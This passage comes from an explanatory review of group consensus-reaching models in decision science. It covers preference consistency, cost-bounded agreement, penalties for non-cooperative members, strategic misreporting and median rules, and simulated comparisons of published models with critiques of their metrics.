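Suppose one member gives 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.94 for A over C, and another gives 0.5 for all three. Both sets of preferences meet the condition, but their averages of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.72 do not, because the third value would have to be 0.78. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios, as Dong and Saaty's model does for its own format, would preserve this kind of consistency.

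Mild contradictions in the members' tables can add up to a serious one in the group's table. The three people below each rank the options clearly: the first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Person 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Person 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

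On average, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle known as Condorcet's paradox. If person 1 moves more than 30% of the way toward this average, their own preferences become circular too. Anyone who keeps moving toward the same average eventually ends up with circular preferences, whatever their retention rate, so a moderator should check the collective table for cycles before advising anyone to move toward it.

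A program that searches for agreement directly can make members' preferences less consistent. Das and Kar (2014), in *Consensus and Consistency Level Optimization of Fuzzy Preference Relation*, combine consensus and consistency in one score, with weights of 0.65 and 0.35. They use simulated annealing, a search method that tries random changes and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. For four experts and four options, consensus rose from 0.74 to 0.91, while consistency fell from 0.93 to 0.87. Das and Kar attribute the fall to the greater weight on consensus.

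The suggested preferences reverse the view of three of the four experts, which is a larger problem than the fall in consistency. These three initially preferred the second option to the fourth, with values of 0.77, 0.70 and 0.60, while the last expert gave it 0.20. The search returned 0.07, 0.20, 0.10 and 0, so all four would now strongly prefer the fourth option. The score does not penalize moving experts away from their original preferences, so the search could reach agreement on a view that only one of them had held. Limiting change or including the harmony degree in the score would have made this result much less likely.

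Liu and colleagues track consistency, consensus and cost, and show that improving one can worsen another. When they move one of the outlying members 40% of the way toward a trust-weighted preference instead of 20%, that member becomes more consistent, but the adjustment costs more and the member agrees less with the group. Agreement can fall because the model measures consensus against the plain average, not the trust-weighted preference. The researchers offer three models, which maximize consistency, maximize consensus or minimize cost while keeping the other two quantities within limits. A group can choose the model that fits its decision, but it still has to set the limits.

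The 2022 adaptive model uses consistency to decide who has to change most. It sorts members into three classes by consistency and, like the credibility mechanism of Cabrerizo and colleagues, searches for disagreement most broadly in the lowest class. In the case study, four experts with consistency levels of 0.38, 0.37, 0.76 and 0.91 choose an energy storage technology on three criteria. The first two fall in the lowest class, and each has to reconsider seven pairs. The argument for the rule is that contradictory answers may indicate limited knowledge, and that a program can calculate consistency, whereas credibility depends on other people's ratings.

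Consistency can be calculated objectively, but it is a poor proxy for knowledge. A member who enters 0.5 for every pair is perfectly consistent but has expressed no preference. Under this model, that member would receive the fewest requests to change their answers and, since consistency also sets the weights, would have the most influence on the collective preference. Someone who has thought hard about a difficult choice may well give slightly inconsistent answers. It is better to show members their contradictions and ask which answer they meant, since there is no particular reason to treat the group's preference as the correction.

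### The most agreement a budget can buy

A group can also set the budget first and then find the most agreement it allows. The threshold table by Sun and colleagues can be used this way too. For the running example, the next table shows how close all five members can get to the collective preference under each budget.

| Budget | Largest distance to the collective preference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 |
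| 1 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.06 |
| 3.80 | 0 |

The first unit reduces the largest distance by 0.44, and the third by less than 0.08. A moderator with limited time for persuasion can use such a table to see when further rounds are no longer worthwhile.

The result depends on the group's aim. With a budget of 2, everybody can be within 0.14 of the collective preference, which requires member 5 to move from 1 to 0.27. Alternatively, members 1 to 4 can agree exactly on 0.09, at a cost of 1.98, while member 5 stays at 1. If the aim is full agreement among as many members as possible, the lowest-cost plan leaves out whoever is hardest to bring in. That may suit a committee that can act by majority, but it would not work for a treaty that all parties have to carry out.

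Like a budget model, Liu and colleagues' model for maximum consensus limits cost, meaning the change to members' preferences, but only loosely. It requires only that a weighted mix of consistency and low cost passes a threshold, which is 0.5 in their example. If the two have equal weight, a consistency level of 0.9 would allow an average change of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. High consistency, which requires no concession from the member, would then allow almost any change to their preferences. A group that wants to protect its members' preferences should limit cost separately.

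### Agreement or a record of disagreement

The usual reason for accepting these drawbacks, given by Labella and colleagues, is that an agreed solution is "generally more appreciated by the group and stakeholders". Cao and colleagues add that an acceptable level of consensus is key to a stable decision that the group can implement. These are good reasons to want members to support the result, but weaker reasons to want their scores to be close together, because similarity measures, according to *Group Decision-Making System with Sentiment Analysis of Discussion Chat* (2025), leave out whether an individual expert is satisfied or agrees with the final decision.

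People can accept a decision without changing their preferences. In the 2022 adaptive model, consensus is a state in which a majority accepts a course of action and the minority agrees to go along with it. *Composite Consensus-Building Process* (2022) presents a procedure based on acceptance. Participants rank the options and state which ones they could accept, and the group first discusses an option that everyone could accept. If this fails, it discusses a compromise chosen with fairness in mind. Participants can also create new options during the discussion and restart the process with them.

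The three students from the first section scored Athens 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and Belfast 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. If each student accepts any city they score at 0.5 or more, all three accept Belfast without changing a score. The earlier round of feedback ended with Athens, which the third student still scored below 0.5. Belfast had a lower average score than Athens, but choosing it let each student keep their own preferences.

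Some groups have no option that everyone can accept. A moderator can then keep pressing for agreement, or let the group decide without it and record who disagrees. Pressing is worthwhile as long as members are still hearing new reasons. It is also worth a lot of effort if the decision will fail without every member's cooperation. If the group can act without the dissenters, it has little to gain from changing their scores.

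The adjusted numbers also leave out information that others may need. Under the minimum-cost outcome, the five members could report a collective preference of 0.16 and a consensus degree of 0.85. A manager who read this would assume that the group was nearly united against the option, and wouldn't know that one member had given it the highest possible score. If that member had seen a benefit the others had missed, the report would omit the only sign of it. A few more lines would be enough to report the original scores next to the final ones, each member's harmony degree, and whether each member accepts the decision. The group could then return to the disagreement if the decision turned out badly.

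## Members who refuse to move or misreport their preferences

Under many feedback rules, a member can pull the collective preference toward their own by ignoring the advice. Suppose member 5 of the running example keeps a score of 1 while the other four follow the retention formula at 0.8. The collective preference, which would otherwise stay at 0.26, rises because the others keep moving toward a mean that includes member 5's unchanged score. The group needs nine rounds instead of three to reach a threshold of 0.85, and by then the collective preference is 0.41. If the rounds continued, everyone's score would approach 1, just as one stubborn member draws everyone to their opinion in the influence models.

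Besides delaying the process, non-cooperative members gain influence because the others cooperate. This gain in influence is the main argument for doing something about them.

### Why large groups have more trouble

In a group of five, the moderator can ask member 5 to explain their position, but this is hard to do with dozens of members. In *A Consensus Model to Detect and Manage Noncooperative Behaviors*, Palomares, Martínez and Herrera (2014) also point out that large groups usually contain coalitions with shared interests, and that a coalition biases the collective preference when its members move together against the rest.

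Such a coalition can be small. If a share s of the group holds one end of the scale and everyone else holds the other, the average distance between pairs of members is about 2s(1 − s). In a group of a hundred, a coalition of nine is enough to keep the consensus degree below 0.85.

Researchers disagree about how many members make a group "large". Chao, Kou and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale group decision-making with non-cooperative behaviors and heterogeneous preferences*, put the threshold at more than 20, and Jiang (2023), in *Non-Cooperative Behavior Management in Large-Scale Group Decision-Making Considering the Altruistic Behaviors*, at more than 11. Most models for such groups first sort members with similar preferences into clusters, then treat each cluster as one party to the negotiation. Sorting fifty members into five clusters reduces the number of pairs to compare from 1,225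 to ten, so a moderator can see which clusters are far apart and ask them for concessions.

Similar scores don't guarantee that people can negotiate as one party, so Jiang adds trust to the clustering. Two members who trust each other strongly must be in the same cluster, and two who hardly trust each other can't be. The program averages the preferences of each pair that must stay together, so members who prefer one option to another at 0.8 and 0.6 enter the calculation as one member at 0.7. Every clustering method represents a cluster by its average, which hides disagreement within the cluster.

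### Detecting members who move away

Palomares and colleagues use fuzzy clustering, in which every member belongs to every cluster to some degree. With their settings, the degree is inversely proportional to the member's distance from the cluster's center. If there are two clusters, a member who is 0.1 from one center and 0.3 from the other belongs to the first to the degree 0.75 and to the second to the degree 0.25. One center stays fixed at the collective preference, to show who gathers around it and who doesn't. The program recalculates each of the other centers as an average of all the members, weighted by these degrees, then recalculates the degrees, and repeats both steps until the degrees settle.

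From the second round on, the program compares the clusters with those of the round before. It treats a cluster as a coalition against the consensus if three things are true:

- it has nearly the same members as a cluster in the previous round
- its center is no closer to the collective preference than it was
- members have become more attached to it, or less attached to the collective preference

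The program looks for lone objectors later, once the consensus degree has passed a second, lower threshold (0.75 in the example). These are members who don't clearly belong to any cluster and who are either further than average from the collective preference or moving away from it.

Everybody starts with a weight of 1. When the program detects a member, it applies this formula:

new weight = old weight × (1 − member's distance to the collective preference / largest distance of any member)

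The penalty is severe. A detected member who is further from the collective preference than anybody else drops to zero at once.

The second rule makes members who have already had one penalty more likely to get another, whatever they do. A coalition with its full weight can stand still and the others will come closer to it, so the rule doesn't catch it. Once a penalty reduces its weight, the collective preference shifts away from it, and standing still looks like moving away. In the running example, member 5 starts 0.74 from the collective preference. After one round in which only the others move, the distance is 0.72 if member 5 keeps their weight and 0.82 if they have lost it.

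### The experiment with fifty members

Palomares and colleagues tried the method on a commission of 50 members that has to respond to a discovery of fossil fuels in the Spanish province of Jaén. The options are to leave the fuels alone, to let a national company look for gas, to let a multinational look for oil, or to have the regional government do research first. The group starts at a consensus degree of 0.63 and has at most ten rounds to reach the threshold of 0.85. The researchers ran the process once without the reduced weights, once with them only in the collective preference, and once with them in both the collective preference and the consensus degree. In the third run, a pair of members counts only as much as the lower of their two weights.

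| Where the reduced weights count | Final consensus degree | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.744 | 10 |
| Collective preference | 0.802 | 10 |
| Collective preference and consensus degree | 0.857 | 6 |

Only the last version reached the threshold. Palomares and colleagues take this as confirmation that detecting and penalizing non-cooperative members works. But they also report that the two penalties produce about the same collective preference, and that the stronger one mainly makes the consensus degree rise faster. The stronger penalty therefore brings the group to the threshold largely by leaving the dissenters out of the measurement.

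The result also depends on the number of clusters. Four clusters, one per option, worked well. With too many, the program detected so much misbehavior that it cut nearly everyone's weight, and the group converged no better than with no penalty. In that case, the method was detecting differences of opinion as well as obstruction.

The researchers simulated the members' behavior and left a test with real people for later. An earlier workshop paper, Palomares, Martínez and Herrera's *A Fuzzy Clustering Approach for Non-cooperative Behavior Detection in Consensus Reaching Processes*, doesn't add independent support, because its consensus degrees match those of the fifty-member commission to five decimal places in five of the six rounds, even though it describes 41 students choosing a restaurant.

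### Agreement without a change of mind

Ten students are choosing between Athens and Belfast. Six mildly prefer Athens, scoring it 0.6 and Belfast 0.5. The other four strongly prefer Belfast, scoring it 0.7 and Athens 0.1. The table shows what happens as the moderator cuts the weight of the four, using Palomares and colleagues' method of weighting pairs. Nobody changes a score, so any effect in the table comes from the weights and not from persuasion.

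| Weight of each of the four | Consensus degree | Athens | Belfast | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.58 | Belfast |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.55 | Belfast |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Athens |
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Athens |

Halving the four members' weights raises the group's agreement above a threshold of 0.85. Removing them produces perfect agreement but also changes the winner. The penalty formula would immediately give the result in the last row, because the four are equally far from the collective preference and nobody is further. Palomares and colleagues acknowledge that the shift in the collective preference may affect the final decision.

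The students could have reached the result in the last row by voting, since Athens wins six to four. But a vote would have recorded four people against, while a consensus degree of 1 suggests that there were none.

### Asking first, and letting members judge one another

In Dong, Zhü and Cooper's *Gaining consensus in a moderated group* (2017), as in Dong and Saaty's model for ratio comparisons, the moderator first asks the member who fits the group least to revise a judgment, and lowers that member's weight only if they refuse. The 2017 paper applies its model to the choice of a brake-pad supplier for the carmaker Chery. It also proves that the model converges, a guarantee that Dong and Saaty gave up. If members refuse every request, though, agreement can come only from the changes in weights.

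Asking members first is an improvement because they can answer with a reason. But in the model as described, a member can then only change their judgment or receive a lower weight. A member who refuses because they know something the others don't loses influence in the same way as one who refuses out of spite.

Another approach lets members, rather than the moderator, determine the weights. Dong, Zhang and Herrera-Viedma proposed in 2016 that members rate one another, to deal with people who express opinions dishonestly or refuse to change them. This is impractical in large groups, since fifty members would have to give 2,450 ratings on every criterion. *A self-management mechanism to manage non-cooperative behaviors*, by Zhao, Dong and colleagues, therefore has each member rate the other subgroups from 0 to 100 on professional skill, fairness and cooperation. The program converts the average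 ratings into subgroup weights, then uses these to update each member's weight.

In 1,000 simulated runs for each setting, with ten non-cooperative members in groups of 30 to 80, groups whose weights followed cooperation ratings reached a consensus threshold of 0.9 more often and in fewer rounds than groups with fixed weights. However, the simulation assumes that everyone else takes 20 points off the cooperation rating of a subgroup that stays far from the group. It doesn't test whether real members would mark down obstructers this way, or whether they would also mark down a subgroup that is difficult but right, or a rival whose influence they want to reduce.

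Jiang relies on generosity as well as penalties. Most models assume that members can at most accept the advice in full. Jiang lets members who trust a refuser move further than advised to compensate. This keeps more of the refuser's preference in the result, but the members who compensate give up more of their own. If members lose nothing by refusing because colleagues cover for them, more members have a reason to refuse.

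### Minority or obstruction

One objection to all these mechanisms is that they silence people who have good reasons to disagree, so the group loses their information when it might matter most. Such dissent is easily confused with non-cooperation. Chao and colleagues, for example, name "non-cooperative behaviors or minority opinions" as a single challenge for large groups. They apply their model to a poverty-reduction project on the Qinghai-Tibet plateau, where participants choose who gets financial help and many applicants have no credit history. There, one dissenter who knows a family could be better informed than everyone else.

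*Towards secure judgments aggregation in AHP* (Kułakowski, Szybowski and colleagues, 2023) defends penalties most directly. It argues that honest, professional experts should mostly agree, so an outlier is probably either dishonest or unprofessional, and the group has good reason to reduce that expert's influence either way.

They support this with simulated bribery. In each of 4,000 decisions, 20 experts compared five to seven options. A briber paid the strongest supporters of the leading option to rate the runner-up nine times as good as the other options and the leader one ninth as good as the others. The attack succeeded every time, usually with one to three bribed experts. In cases where the judgments contained few contradictions, giving less weight to experts whose judgments were far from the group's restored the original winner 89% of the time, and giving less weight to experts who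 contradicted themselves restored it 85% of the time.

These are good results against bribery, but the setup favors the method. The honest experts' tables are all random distortions of one common ranking, so only the bribed experts have a really different view. In a group with an honest minority, the same rule would cut the minority's weight. The argument also doesn't apply to matters of taste, such as the students' choice of city.

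It is better to distinguish minority opinions from non-cooperative behavior before penalizing anyone. Xu, Du and Chen's 2015 model for emergency decisions deals with both and, as Chao and colleagues describe it, measures non-cooperation by how members modify their opinions. This works better than measuring how far members are from the group, because it doesn't penalize someone who started far away but is moving closer. It still doesn't protect a member who has a good reason not to move. Scores alone can't identify such a member, so someone has to hear the reason.

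Before cutting any weight, a moderator could ask the outlying members to explain their scores to the whole group and let the others revise theirs. If a penalty follows, the group should also see the consensus degree and the winner under the original weights. In the example of the ten students, these would be 0.81 and Belfast, and the six could then decide openly whether to overrule the four.

### Exaggerating first and conceding later

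Refusal is easy to notice, but a member who misreports their preference at the start can get a better result while looking cooperative throughout. Suppose member 3 of the running example really wants a result of 0.36. With a weight of 0.25, they can raise the collective preference from 0.26 to 0.36 by reporting 0.76. Everyone then follows the retention formula at 0.8.

| | Member 3 reports honestly | Member 3 exaggerates |
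|---|---|---|
| First score | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Collective preference in every round | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Rounds to reach 0.85 | 3 | 5 |
| Last score | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Apparent concession | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Member 3 gets the result they wanted and appears to have given up more than anyone except member 5. Their harmony degree would be 0.73, which might lead a moderator to ask less of them next time. The detection rules wouldn't flag member 3, who moves toward the group in every round. Penalties for refusal can therefore push a strategic member to exaggerate, while an honest member who refuses to move is penalized.

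Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism*, studied what happens when every member tries to pull a weighted mean toward their own target. They prove that a Nash equilibrium, a set of reports that no member can improve on alone, always exists. If all the targets differ, every member except at most one reports an extreme value in equilibrium. If there is an exception, the mean equals that member's target.

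In the running example, the equilibrium reports are 0, 0, 0.69, 1 and 1, so only member 3 reports a value between the extremes. The collective preference is 0.36. The consensus degree falls from 0.74 to just under 0.60, although the members' real preferences have not changed.

Repeated rounds make misreporting easier. Li and colleagues point out that members who adjust one at a time need to know only the others' latest reports, not their true targets. Starting from honest scores, the five members would reach the equilibrium on their second turn. Li and colleagues also find similar exaggeration when members know only their own targets, so keeping targets secret doesn't solve the problem.

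### Which rules resist it

Several results suggest that no general rule can prevent misreporting when a group chooses among options. *Strategic manipulation in group decisions with pairwise comparisons* (Sasaki, 2023) models such decisions as a game. According to Kułakowski and colleagues, it finds that honest judgments are a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the others do) only in very few situations. Vaish, Misra and colleagues prove that a voting rule for pairwise comparisons can be manipulated in principle whenever every option has some chance of winning. Strada and Kułakowski (2022), in *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method*, give three algorithms for manipulating a decision by bribing experts, hoping that knowing them will help with defense.

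Another option is to allow strategic changes and study where they lead. In iterative voting, one voter at a time changes their ballot to get a better result, as people do when they edit their answers in an online poll for a meeting time. *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues, 2013) presents this as a possible route to consensus. Earlier work had shown that the process always stops under plurality voting, but may never stop under most other rules if voters can change their ballots freely.

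Grandi and colleagues restrict how voters may change their ballots. In the simplest version, a voter may move their second choice to the top, and only if the current winner is neither their first nor their second choice. Each voter can do this at most once, so the process always stops. In simulations with 50 voters and five candidates, they looked at elections in which one candidate would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote. Both plurality and the single transferable vote elected that candidate more often after the restricted changes than before. However, the process ends when nobody has a permitted change left, which makes the result stable. It isn't an agreement, because voters have changed their ballots without changing their preferences.

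A consensus rule can resist misreporting when the group has to settle on a single number and each member likes a result less the further it is from their ideal. Li and colleagues cite Hervé Moulin's 1980 theorem that, in this setting, the rules that give nobody a reason to lie are the generalized medians, which take the median of the members' reports and some fixed values. One of these is the cost-weighted median, the point of full agreement with the lowest total cost when costs are linear. In the running example, it stays at 0.09 even if member 3 reports 1.

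This protection covers the scores but not the costs. If member 3 claimed a unit cost of 7 instead of 4, the minimum-cost point would move to 0.36, so the moderator has to set the costs independently. The protection also weakens when the group accepts less than full agreement. If everybody only has to come within 0.2 of the collective preference, member 3 can raise the minimum-cost result from 0.178 to 0.186 by reporting 1. The same lie would raise the mean much more, from 0.26 to 0.42.

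Medians don't protect a choice between options from misreporting either. Suppose three students score Athens 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2, and Belfast 0.65, 0.5 and 0.3. Athens wins with a median of 0.6 to Belfast's 0.5. The first student slightly prefers Belfast, and can make it win by scoring Athens 0, which lowers Athens's median to 0.2.

Groups also have reasons to keep using the mean. Li and colleagues mention that it can give better estimates, that it is easier to explain to the public, and that some policymakers want people with extreme views to have a voice even if this invites cheating. The last reason brings back the problem of minorities, because the median ignores how far away a score is. This prevents exaggerated scores from pulling it, but also prevents it from reflecting an honest member's unusually strong objection.

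## Comparing the models in simulation

Most papers demonstrate a new consensus model on an example that its designers chose. Running several models on the same preferences is a fairer test, but it is difficult with people because a group that has reached agreement can't go back to its original opinions and try another model. Researchers at the University of Jaén in Spain therefore use AFRYCA ("A Framework for the Analysis of Consensus Approaches"), a program that runs published models with simulated group members.

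### How AFRYCA simulates a group

The user enters the members' preferences or has AFRYCA generate them, then picks a model, a consensus threshold and a limit on rounds. The program reports the consensus degree at the start and end, the number of rounds, and the final ranking of the options. It also draws a map that shows each member as a dot, with members who have similar preferences close together.

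Two settings control how members respond to advice, the chance that a member accepts a suggestion and the size of the change if they do. With a chance of 0.8 and a change of 0.05, a member advised to raise a judgment of 0.40 moves to 0.45 four times out of five and otherwise stays at 0.40. In a second behavior pattern, members can also "defend" their position by moving away from the group.

These settings leave out most of what affects a real member's response. The chance of accepting a suggested change is the same for a small concession as for giving up a favorite option, and no argument can alter it. The settings have no effect on models without feedback, because in those models the program makes all the changes.

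### Eight students, six models, two destinations

Labella and colleagues used AFRYCA to run six models on the eight students' choice among Athens, Portsmouth, Belfast and Chengdu. AFRYCA generated the students' pairwise judgments, and the simulated students accepted every suggestion.

Four of the models give feedback. The model by Herrera-Viedma, Herrera and Chiclana (2002) compares rankings, the one by Chiclana and colleagues (2008) also checks individual consistency, and the one by Kacprzyk and Zadrożny (2010) uses soft consensus. The fourth is by Rodríguez and colleagues (2018). The other two models, by Wu and Xu (2012) and Zhang and colleagues (2012), change the preferences automatically. Wu and Xu's model changes one member's preferences per round, and Zhang and colleagues' model solves a single optimization problem.

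| Model | Feedback | Rounds | Final consensus degree | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Viedma and colleagues, 2002 | Yes | 3 | 0.88 | Portsmouth |
| Chiclana and colleagues, 2008 | Yes | 12 | 0.85 | Portsmouth |
| Kacprzyk and Zadrożny, 2010 | Yes | 9 | 0.88 | Chengdu |
| Rodríguez and colleagues, 2018 | Yes | 11 | 0.85 | Chengdu |
| Wu and Xu, 2012 | No | 16 | 0.86 | Portsmouth |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2012 | No | 1 | 0.85 | Portsmouth |

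The same students with the same preferences would go to Portsmouth under four models and to Chengdu under the other two. All six models ranked these two cities first and second, so the students probably liked them about equally. But since nobody refused any advice, the choice of model decided where they would go.

The models differ both in how they change preferences and in how they combine them to pick the best option, and it isn't clear which of these led to the different rankings. Labella and colleagues report only the final rankings, so Kacprzyk and Zadrożny's model might have put Chengdu first before any student changed a judgment. Applying the same choice rule to all six sets of final preferences would show whether the changes favored different cities.

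A moderator who has already seen the preferences could pick the model that leads to their own favorite and truthfully report that the group passed its consensus threshold. A group can prevent this by choosing the model before anyone states a preference. It can still run the other models afterward as a check, and discuss the top two options further if the models disagree.

The number of rounds is a poor basis for choosing a model, as Labella and colleagues also conclude. The 16 rounds of Wu and Xu's model involve 16 changes to a member's table, while three rounds of the 2002 model can involve up to 24. Zhang and colleagues' model needs only one round because it involves no discussion.

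### Scoring a model against the cheapest solution

Labella and colleagues instead propose a cost metric that compares the total change a model makes to the members' preferences, D, with the total change the minimum-cost solution makes, M. In the comparison, every member has a unit cost of 1.

- If D is at most M, the score is 1 − D/M.
- If D is larger than M, the score is M/D − 1.

A score of 0 is the best and means that the model changed the preferences as much as the minimum-cost solution did. A score of 0.5 means that it changed them half as much, which is too little to meet the conditions of the minimum-cost model. A score of −0.5 means that it changed them twice as much as necessary. Scores near 1 and −1 are equally bad.

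To show how the score behaves, the table compares the minimum-cost solution for the running example with proportional adjustment at a retention rate of 0.8. It uses total cost instead of total change because the five members have different unit costs. The minimum-cost solution costs 1.55 and keeps every member within 0.2 of the collective preference, with an average distance of at most 0.15.

| Rounds | Cost | Average distance | Largest distance | Score |
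|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.49 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.38 | −0.23 |

After two rounds the score is almost perfect, although the group meets neither condition. After three rounds the negative score suggests too much change, but member 5 is still almost twice the allowed distance from the collective preference. The score compares only the amount of change, so it can't show whether the right members moved in the right direction. It should therefore supplement the distances, not replace them.

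### The published scores

For the published comparison, Labella and colleagues gave large changes extra weight to penalize models that let members who agree make up for one who doesn't. They multiplied each member's average change x by 1 + 1000x/(1 − x) before adding up the members' changes, so a change of 0.08 is multiplied by about 88 and a change of 0.22 by about 283. In their three-member example, this raises a model's score from 0.59 to 0.84.

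The next table gives the amplified scores. Each column is for one permitted distance, the furthest any member may be from the collective preference in the minimum-cost solution.

| Model | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Viedma and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.29 | −0.60 |
| Chiclana and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
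| Kacprzyk and Zadrożny | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Rodríguez and colleagues | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.59 | −0.77 |
| Wu and Xu | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.07 | −0.35 | −0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Labella and colleagues conclude that Rodríguez and colleagues' model comes closest to genuine agreement, and that Zhang and colleagues' model gives the worst solution at every permitted distance. The table supports this only in part. Rodríguez and colleagues' model is closest to 0 up to a distance of 0.1, but Wu and Xu's is closest at 0.15, and the 2002 model is closest at 0.2 and 0.3. At 0.3, Rodríguez and colleagues' model is the furthest from 0 of the six.

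The strict columns also hold the models to a condition they weren't designed to meet. Keeping everybody within 0.05 of the collective preference means a consensus degree of at least 0.95, but the researchers set the models to stop at 0.85. A model can therefore score poorly in these columns even if it worked as configured. Rodríguez and colleagues' model probably does best there because, on its own measure, the students started further from the threshold and had to change more.

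Labella and colleagues also used two benchmarks, one for models that measure distances to the collective preference and one for models that measure distances between members. In the running example, switching to the second benchmark would change the score after two rounds from 0.04 to 0.30. Scores from different benchmarks are not comparable, even in the same column.

Amplification also makes the score depend on which of two equally good solutions the software returns. Suppose two members compare two options, and one gives a preference of 0 and the other of 1. To come within 0.15 of their mean, they have to move 0.7 in total. One member can move the whole distance, or each can move 0.35. Both solutions make the same total change and meet the same conditions, so without amplification both score 0. With amplification, sharing the change scores 0.77 if the benchmark has one member move, and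 having one member move scores −0.77 if the benchmark shares the change.

The published scores show signs of this. A larger permitted distance can never increase the minimum change, so without amplification a score could only fall or stay the same as that distance grows. But the score for Chiclana and colleagues' model rises from 0.61 to 0.64 when the permitted distance goes from 0.06 to 0.1, and the scores for two other models also rise. The plain score, reported with each member's change, would be easier to interpret.

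*Consensus efficiency in group decision making* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2019) compares models on five criteria rather than a single score: the number of members, options and judgments that change, the cost of the changes, and the number of rounds. In its simulations, the paper's new optimization-based models did best overall. This is unsurprising, since optimization can target such criteria directly. None of the five criteria measures whether the members would support the result.

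### A later score

García-Zamora, Labella and colleagues, in *A Linguistic Metric for Consensus Reaching Processes*, proposed a new metric in 2022 for models whose members answer in words, such as "at least better". They point out that designers often justify their models with simple examples and can choose whichever measure makes the model look best. Their metric runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and also takes account of the consensus degree. A model that misses the threshold scores below 0.5. If it passes, the score is:

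1 − ((d − m)/(1 − m))^(1/3) × (0.5 − 0.1 × e)

Here d is the average change the model made, m is the smallest average change that reaches the threshold, and e is how far the group got from the threshold toward full agreement, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Because of the cube root, the score drops sharply with the first bit of unnecessary change and more slowly after that. If the minimum change is 0.08 and the group only just reaches the threshold, a change of 0.09 lowers the score to 0.89, while a change of 0.16, twice the minimum, lowers it only to 0.78.

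The researchers tested two models on ten sets of random preferences for five members and four options, with a threshold of 0.8. The model by Labella and colleagues averaged 0.849, and the one by Rodríguez and colleagues averaged 0.808. Although these averages are close, the first model changed preferences by about 40% more than necessary and the second by about 80% more. The minimum changes also differ between the two models' runs, which suggests that the models were tested on different random preferences. Running both on the same ten sets would have removed this source of chance.

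The 2020 metric counts leaving somebody far from the group as too little change, but the 2022 metric can count the change needed to bring that person closer as unnecessary. In another example, five friends choose a film series to watch together. At a threshold of 0.8, Labella and colleagues' model scores 0.875 on the 2022 metric, although it leaves one friend 0.44 away from the collective preference on some judgment. The minimum-cost solution that keeps everybody within 0.2 scores 0.939 instead of 1, because the benchmark for that metric has no such limit and so requires less change. A group therefore has to decide whether it wants to bring in its most distant member before it can use either metric to choose a model.

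### Larger groups and members who refuse

There are only eight simulated students, and they always follow the advice. *Can Classical Consensus Models deal with Large Scale Group Decision Making?* (Labella, Martínez and Rodríguez, 2017) had already tested the 2002 model under harder conditions. It simulated a committee of 30 choosing the best film of the year from *La La Land*, *Moonlight*, *Fences* and *Manchester by the Sea*. The committee starts at a consensus degree of 0.60 and needs 0.85.

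| How the members behave | Rounds | Final consensus degree | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accept | 6 | 0.88 | *Moonlight* |
| 80% accept, 20% move away | 8 | 0.87 | *Moonlight* |
| 70% accept, 20% refuse, 10% move away | 8 | 0.86 | *Moonlight* |

The full ranking of the films was also the same each time, which Labella and colleagues take as a sign that the model is robust. In these two studies, the winner changed with the model but not with the members' behavior. But each study uses only one set of preferences, so another committee might have chosen a different film once some members moved away.

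The model also passes the threshold while some of the members who resist remain far from the rest, as the researchers' maps show. When the threshold rose to 0.9, the group in which 20% move away was still short of it after 30 rounds. The researchers attribute this to the averaging in the consensus measure. The 2002 model compares rankings, but the same can happen with scores. If a fifth of the members hold one score and everyone else another, and consensus is measured by the average distance to the mean, the group passes a threshold of 0.85 with a gap of up to 0.47 between the two scores, and a threshold of 0.9 with a gap of up to 0.31.

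*Analyzing the performance of classical consensus models* (Labella, Liu and colleagues, 2018) extended the test to several older models in large groups. According to the 2020 paper, many of these models left members beyond the permitted distance, so its metric penalizes such results heavily.

Thirty members is still a small number for methods meant for large groups. García-Zamora and colleagues note that researchers tested most large-group models with just 20 or 50 members. One of the two models they compared was designed for large groups, yet they ran it with five members. Their benchmark can handle larger groups. The version that measures distances to the collective preference took about four minutes for 2,000 members, while the version that measures distances between members took about 26 minutes for 200. These times are only for calculating the minimum-cost solution, so they don't show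 how a process with feedback would perform in groups of that size.

More recent work on refusal focuses on how to respond to it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Managing non-cooperative behaviors in consensus reaching processes*, distinguish seven types of non-cooperative behavior. Their program sets members' weights partly by their behavior in earlier rounds and responds differently at different stages. They report that this makes the process more efficient. An efficiency gain is weak evidence for such a scheme unless the researchers also report results with equal weights, because reweighting alone can produce the gain.

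## Experiments with groups of people

In simulations, the researcher sets how often members accept advice, so only experiments with people can show how members really respond. An experiment can measure whether members' opinions move closer over the rounds, whether members are satisfied with the outcome, and whether the decision is good. A group can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others, so convergence does not show that members are satisfied or that the decision is good.

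### Tests of the formal models

Controlled tests of the formal consensus models with people are hard to find. Nearly all the evidence comes from worked examples and simulated groups. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign some groups to use a model and others to talk freely or vote, then compare the decisions and ask members whether they accept them. This would be fairly cheap, since the programs exist and the groups can be small.

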